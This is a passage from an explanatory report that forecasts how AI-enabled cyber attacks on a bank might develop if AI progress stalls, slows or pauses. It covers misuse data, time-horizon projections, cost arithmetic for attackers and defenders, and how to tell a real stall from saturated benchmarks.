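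Data on AI misuse show a clearer change. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

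The researchers acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the rise. The score also counts how much the model can contribute, so a more capable model could raise the score before any attack did more damage. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail.

The same accounts show a gap between what models could do and what most attackers used them for. About two-thirds used AI to develop malware, but only 54 users (6.5%) used it for lateral movement within a network. AISI's ranges test this skill, and models were already getting partway through them. Those 54 users had higher average risk scores than the rest.

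Losses are even harder to connect to AI. A single theft the size of Binance's can dominate a year's total, so a rise or fall may depend on one or two events. Losses also depend on the number of attackers, the price of cryptocurrency and the quality of companies' defences, all of which change. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare similar attacks with and without it, but victims often can't tell whether their attackers used AI.

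The answer depends on the effect being measured. Recorded vulnerabilities jumped within weeks of Mythos Preview's release, but so did spending. Attackers' use of AI has grown, but at least until March 2026 it lagged well behind what the models could do. Nobody can yet separate AI's effect on the frequency or cost of attacks from other causes, so the forecaster has no basis for raising the bank's expected losses in step with a time horizon.

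The lack of a matching rise in real attacks is little reassurance either. Mandiant's data end in December 2025 and Anthropic's in March 2026, just before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. By early November 2026, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the new models' abilities, but the strongest of those models had been available for only weeks or months, often with restrictions.

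## How do cyber forecasts change if progress stalls?

In early 2026 most attackers were using only part of what AI models could do, so their methods could keep changing for years after the models stopped improving. To forecast for a stall, the bank's forecaster therefore has to work out which predictions need better models and which need only more people using existing ones. She also has to specify what kind of stall she means.

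### Stall, slowdown, pause or freeze

In a stall, frontier capabilities stay where they are. In a slowdown, they keep improving, but the doubling time gets longer. In a pause, progress stops temporarily, perhaps because developers agree to wait or a conflict cuts off the supply of chips. Developers can also freeze public releases while their internal models keep improving, an option that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly debating in November 2026.

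Customers could hardly tell these situations apart in the first few months, because few or no new models would beat the old records in any of them. After a one-year pause in development, developers resume where they stopped, but after a one-year freeze on releases, they can release a whole year's progress in a day. If cyber time horizons had kept doubling every 4.7 months inside the companies, the best public model's horizon would then jump 5.9-fold. A spy agency that stole an internal model during the freeze would also be ahead of every defender who relied on public models.

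### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

The four scenarios that Bengio and colleagues presented come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe them in full in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They used evidence up to October 2025 and considered all four scenarios plausible, but gave no probabilities.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
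|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like 2025: quick at many tasks, but unreliable and dependent on detailed human help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined computer work | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the steady doubling of chips' computing power |
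| Progress accelerates | Equal to or better than humans at most or all cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues list several possible causes of a stall. Larger training runs and stronger reasoning systems could bring diminishing returns, developers could run short of computing power or other inputs, investment could fall sharply, or researchers could fail to find major new methods. Hobbs and colleagues add that public caution or government policy could stall development, deliberately or by accident. But they think researchers will probably find some new methods by 2030, and that scaling would likely bring small improvements even if the returns were disappointing. Both are stronger reasons to doubt a complete halt than to doubt a slowdown.

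Hobbs and colleagues also estimated that in mid-2030 AI would succeed more than half the time on software tasks of up to 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows and 24 days if it continues. The stall figure is double what models could do in 2025. The 24-day figure fits a task length that starts at two hours and doubles every seven months, reaching about 565 hours, so these must be 24-hour days rather than working days. The two-day figure fits if each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.

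On this measure, AI has already passed the level at which it stalls in the OECD's scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper, and even the low end of METR's range for it was about 5 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, it is ten times the level in the stall scenario and close to the 48 hours the OECD expected in 2030 if progress slowed. In that case, a stall that began in December 2026 would leave software ability in 2030 roughly where the slowdown scenario put it.

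The scenarios include no estimate for hacking, so the forecaster can't take a cyber forecast directly from these figures. In one variant, general progress stalls but AI keeps getting better at narrow work such as coding and mathematics. In another, the underlying systems hardly improve, but developers make AI agents better at checking their own progress. Either variant could bring large gains in cyber ability, because a computer can check many cyber tasks automatically. Scores on a general index could therefore stay flat while scores on hacking rise.

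### Rerunning the 54-hour projection

The earlier projection started from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025 and doubled it every 4.7 months, giving about 54 hours by September 2028. Suppose instead that growth had stopped after 12 months:

$$16 \times 2^{12/4.7} \approx 94 \text{ minutes}$$

If growth had continued at half speed after those 12 months, the doubling time for the remaining 24 months would have been 9.4 months:

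$$16 \times 2^{12/4.7} \times 2^{24/9.4} \approx 551 \text{ minutes} \approx 9 \text{ hours}$$

A one-year pause followed by a full recovery gives the same result in September 2028 as the half-speed path. Two years at half speed produce as much growth as one year at full speed, so both paths have had 24 months' worth of full-speed growth by then, and they diverge afterward.

| Path after September 2026 | September 2027 | September 2028 | September 2030 |
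|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9 hours | 54 hours | 1,857 hours |
| One-year pause, then full speed | 94 minutes | 9 hours | 316 hours |
| Half speed | 3.8 hours | 9 hours | 54 hours |
| Lasting stall | 94 minutes | 94 minutes | 94 minutes |

The horizon after a pause is the same in 2028 as the one after a permanent slowdown, but by 2030 it is almost six times as long. A bank could therefore ignore the difference if it planned only to 2028, but not if it planned to 2030.

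These figures show how sensitive the projection is to a stall and don't predict what one would look like. Current models have already passed 94 minutes. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. If, for illustration, the true 80% horizon were eight hours in December 2026, a stall would keep it there, while the 4.7-month doubling trend would take it to about 177 hours by September 2028. The bank would face attackers with far more capable AI if the trend continued, but even with a stall, their AI could be much better than the 94-minute figure implies.

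A one-year pause in AI progress delays every future ability by a year, whereas a slowdown changes long-range forecasts the most. If progress continues at half speed, the remaining wait doubles, so an ability that was 10 months away arrives in 20 months and one that was 30 months away arrives in 60.

### After the frontier stops

Open-weight models trail the frontier by a lag of $L$ months, so they would keep improving for a while after it stops. If the frontier stops in month $s$ and the lag stays the same, they catch up in month $s + L$. With AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027, even if nobody built a better closed model. The horizon of attackers who rely on open-weight models would therefore roughly double or almost triple after the frontier had stopped.

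The cause of the stall could change this. If chips became scarce everywhere or investors stopped funding AI, open-weight developers might also slow down or stop giving their models away. If only the leading American companies ran into trouble, the lag might shrink.

Restrictions on closed models would also lose most of their value. As long as new models keep improving, withholding the newest ones keeps attackers several months behind. After a stall, the restrictions delay attackers only once, for $L$ months, until they can download an equally good model.

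AI of a given ability would probably also get cheaper to use. Bengio and colleagues calculate that, if methods keep improving at the fast end of current estimates, developers could match today's capabilities in 2030 with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power. In the think tank CFG's "Plateau" scenario, AI runs into technical limits, and smaller, cheaper models that run on local machines become dominant. But if progress stalled because researchers ran out of ideas, costs might also fall more slowly.

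Lower costs matter to attackers because they can afford to fail. Ignoring its other expenses, a criminal group makes money on average if

$$p \times V > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $V$ is the payoff from a success and $c$ is the cost of an attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168. If a successful attack on a small company brought in $20,000, an invented figure, the group would break even with a success rate of 0.84%. If the cost then fell threefold a year for two years, to about $19, it would need less than 0.1%. The model wouldn't have improved at all, but many companies that had not been worth attacking would have become targets.

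Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect this. They argue that AI makes it affordable to attack the many small or unusual systems that used to require too much expert labour. To the objection that attackers will be slow to adopt such unreliable tools, they answer that early phishing kits, which help criminals set up fake login pages, were unreliable too, and criminals still made money with them. This is a good reason to expect adoption, but it doesn't show how long adoption will take.

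The software around a model also improves. A developer can give the model better tools, split a job among several copies or add a program that checks its work. Bengio and colleagues note that AI coding assistants took between one and four years to reach widespread use among software developers. If criminals took as long to adopt the models of late 2026, attacks would keep changing from the end of 2027 to the end of 2030, which covers most of the bank's planning period.

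### Who gains from the extra time?

Defenders would also have time to catch up. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, then considered how each would change at different levels of AI capability. At his lowest level, the "status quo", AI helps human experts work faster but makes too many mistakes to work alone. At higher levels it becomes reliable enough to work without supervision, then matches the best human experts. At the highest level, only hard limits constrain it, such as the number of guesses needed to break a random password.

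Lohn found no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence, because AI strengthens some arguments on each side and weakens others. He calls his assessments preliminary. He expects gains even if AI capabilities stay at the status quo level, as more people use AI and build it into their security tools. A stall would leave those gains available to both attackers and defenders.

If progress stalled in December 2026, AI's abilities would span more than one of Lohn's levels. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in all 12 completed runs, while OpenAI's own agents were dependable only on fairly short research tasks. Lohn allows for this kind of mixture, which would probably help attackers more at first because they can abandon failed attempts, while defenders need reliability. A bank, for example, can't accept a patch that shuts down its payment system.

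The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also expects attackers to gain most in the near term. Attackers can use AI to find a flaw, write an exploit and trick an employee in fewer steps and less time. Defenders' work is harder to speed up, because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything. In the longer run, the National Academies think defenders could gain a structural advantage, because they can see inside their own systems and use AI to check and repair them continuously. They give no date for this change, which would require sustained investment.

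If this is right, a stall would help defenders by giving slow work time to finish. A simple model shows why. Let $B_t$ be the number of flaws in a company's systems in month $t$ that the best AI could find, $r$ the share the company fixes each month, and $n$ the number of new ones that appear:

$$B_{t+1} = (1-r)B_t + n$$

If nothing else changes, the number settles at $n/r$. Suppose two companies each start with 1,000 findable flaws and gain 20 a month from new software.

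| Share fixed each month | At the start | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 426 | 205 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,114 | 1,383 |

Both companies face attackers with the same AI, but the first gets much safer while the second gets less safe. If AI kept improving and exposed another 80 old flaws a month, the company that fixed 10% a month would stay at 1,000 flaws. These numbers are invented, and flaws differ greatly in importance. But the model illustrates why a stall could be good news for a bank that patches quickly and of little help to a hospital that can't replace its old machines.

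New code could also add flaws faster than the example assumes. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* cites some experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of cases. CSIS also notes that the best results for AI-enabled defence still come from pilots and controlled settings, and it expects severe vulnerability until organisations have fully installed such defences. It says small businesses, local utilities and volunteer-run software projects in particular need money and technical help.

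The history of the early internet suggests that defenders won't necessarily use the extra time a stall would give them. The National Academies recall that companies in the late 1990s and early 2000s connected computers much faster than they secured them. Better practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance came only after major incidents. A stall might remove the urgency that now pushes companies to patch.

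*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in 2026, includes two futures in which progress slows after 2028. AI reaches the same level in both, but cyber security differs. In "Slow Burn", defences generally keep pace with attacks, AI helps companies fix flaws, and new software contains far fewer of them. In "Open Frontier", open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones, many countries and companies compete at the frontier, and attackers generally outpace defenders. On the scenarios' five-point security scale, "Slow Burn" scores 4 and "Open Frontier" scores 2.

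These two invented futures show that a risk forecast needs assumptions about who has the models and how quickly defenders act, as well as about the rate of progress. They can't prove that wider access makes security worse, since they are invented. Both also include more improvement than a true stall would, because even the lowest capability score stands for systems substantially better than those of 2026.

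### Is it safe to plan on a stall?

Zhuo and colleagues accept that progress could stall but argue that defenders shouldn't plan on it. They say that existing models already strain defences and that AI has often seemed to stand still before a sudden advance, as OpenAI's pre-training did before 2026. GO-Science similarly warns that a long slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough.

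The point about existing models has become stronger since February, when a paper by Zhuo and colleagues listed a best score of 28.9% on CyberGym, the test of finding known flaws. By August, Z.ai had reported 84.5% for its open-weight GLM-5.3. Differences in how the testers ran the models may explain part of that rise, but a stall now would still leave attackers with much better tools than a stall in February would have.

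Zhuo and colleagues also want defenders to train AI agents to hack inside controlled networks, so that defenders can predict attacks. This wider proposal doesn't follow from the advice not to count on a stall, because a company can accept that advice and still prefer to spend its money on replacing old systems.

Over-preparing has drawbacks too. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, or overreact to technical advances with little practical effect. A bank might likewise buy an expensive system to stop attacks that never come, or rush out patches so fast that it causes its own outages. Engineers who work on distant threats also have less time for flaws that criminals are exploiting now.

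An example shows how the forecaster might weigh the two risks. Suppose a defence programme costs $6 million and would prevent $20 million of losses by 2030 if attackers' AI keeps improving, but would prevent nothing if it stalls. The programme pays for itself on average if the probability of continued improvement is above

$$\frac{6}{20} = 30\%$$

She doesn't need an exact probability of a stall to decide. If she thinks the chance of continued improvement is clearly above 30%, the bank should go ahead. If the programme cost $18 million, the threshold would be 90%, so a chance of a stall above 10% would make it a bad investment. This calculation leaves out the bank's possible dislike of very large losses, which would justify spending more.

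Many defences help whether or not progress stalls, including faster patching, tested backups and separate networks for critical systems. Lohn also mentions software that engineers have mathematically proved to be secure. Even a far more intelligent AI couldn't break such software directly, although it might attack the hardware or another assumption behind the proof. The bank could start with these measures and delay spending that only makes sense against much stronger AI, provided it could still act in time if the models kept improving.

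### Which forecasts would survive?

The table shows how a lasting stall from December 2026 would affect the main forecasts discussed earlier, assuming that open-weight developers keep working and attackers keep adopting existing models.

| Forecast | Effect of a stall | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure at scale by 2028 (NCSC) | Survives | Existing models may be good enough |
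| Someone uses AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028 (NCSC) | Survives | A single attack would be enough |
| Open-weight models reach GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability during 2027 (NCSC) | Survives | They only have to catch up |
| Criminals sell AI services that let more people run multi-step attacks by May 2029 (Koch) | Survives | It depends mostly on packaging and price |
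| Assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months (Five Eyes) | Weakens | It stays true only while existing models spread |
| Keeping pace with frontier AI is critical for the next decade (NCSC) | Weakens | Defenders would have to catch up only once |
| Damage rises further when AI can do every benchmark task (Murray and colleagues) | Weakens | AI might never reach that level |
| AI completes 54-hour cyber tasks four times out of five by September 2028 (AISI's trend, extended) | Fails, unless current models can already do it | It needs further growth |
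| One company's AI has a 200,000-hour hacking horizon by December 2027 (Dean) | Fails | It needs rapid acceleration |

The forecasts that a stall in AI progress wouldn't change are mostly about ordinary crime and old systems. They could still turn out wrong for other reasons, for instance if police broke up the main criminal groups.

If progress stalled, the NCSC's prediction that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027" would also be more likely to hold. The effect would be small, because little time remains and existing models can already do much of the work of such attacks in tests.

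A one-year pause would affect the forecasts in the lower half of the table less than a stall would. The 54-hour forecast, for example, would come true a year late if the trend otherwise held. A freeze on public releases would affect Dean's forecast least of all, because it is about a company's best internal model and could come true even if no customer saw that model.

### How would anyone notice a stall?

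A stall might be hard to recognise for a year or more, most simply because tests saturate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded in every completed run on AISI's Zero Energy network, so a chart of success rates there would look like a stall even if later models kept improving.

When a time-horizon test gets too easy, the range of uncertainty grows instead. The top of the 5-to-66-hour range that Lee reports for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 13 times the bottom:

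$$\log_2\left(\frac{66}{5}\right) \approx 3.7 \text{ doublings}$$

The range covers about 13 months of progress at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, and would cover more than 17 months at AISI's 4.7 months for cyber tasks. A forecaster who looked only at such ranges could easily miss a year without progress, or mistake a year of normal progress for a stall.

Opus 4.6's range also overlaps with that of Claude Opus 4.5, its predecessor. METR put the upper bound for Opus 4.5 at roughly 11 hours, 2.3 times its estimated horizon of about five hours. The range was even wider before METR doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, with an upper bound 4.4 times the estimate.

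Comparing Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 task by task shows more clearly whether the newer model improved than comparing their ranges does. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) lists six public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not fully mastered. Opus 4.6 did better on five of them. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one machine-learning task and from 25% to 100% on another. Models may have seen public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these.

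The choice of tasks also affects the size of the measured gain. When METR used only its private tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from just under 12 hours to just over 7. METR attributes the difference mainly to a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did especially well. If a tester stopped using tasks like these between two releases, the results could fail to show a real improvement.

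A better model can get a lower time horizon. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered results were those of a strictly better model, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Forecasters should therefore be suspicious of an apparent decline at only one success rate.

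The scale can also produce a false slowdown. Steadily improving models would pass quickly through the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, then seem to slow down on longer tasks. Before concluding that progress had slowed, the forecaster would need to check whether the bend occurred where the scale itself changes.

Evidence of a real stall would have to come from several tests that the best models still fail. If successive models from different developers made no gains on them, with the same tools and a generous token budget, a stall would become much more likely. Forecasters should also track time and cost, which can keep improving after the success rate stops rising. Bengio and colleagues recommend tracking performance on real-world tasks, how quickly researchers find better methods, and whether new kinds of ability appear.

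Even good public tests couldn't show whether progress had stalled or developers had stopped releasing new models. Testers with access to unreleased models could tell the difference, and developers could make it clear by publishing results for their internal models. If neither group published results, forecasters could look for indirect signs, such as whether developers were still paying for larger training runs.

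The bank could keep its own fixed set of patching and network-defence tasks and run every new model on them. Some of the tasks must be too hard for any current model, or the bank won't be able to tell a stall from a test that has become too easy.
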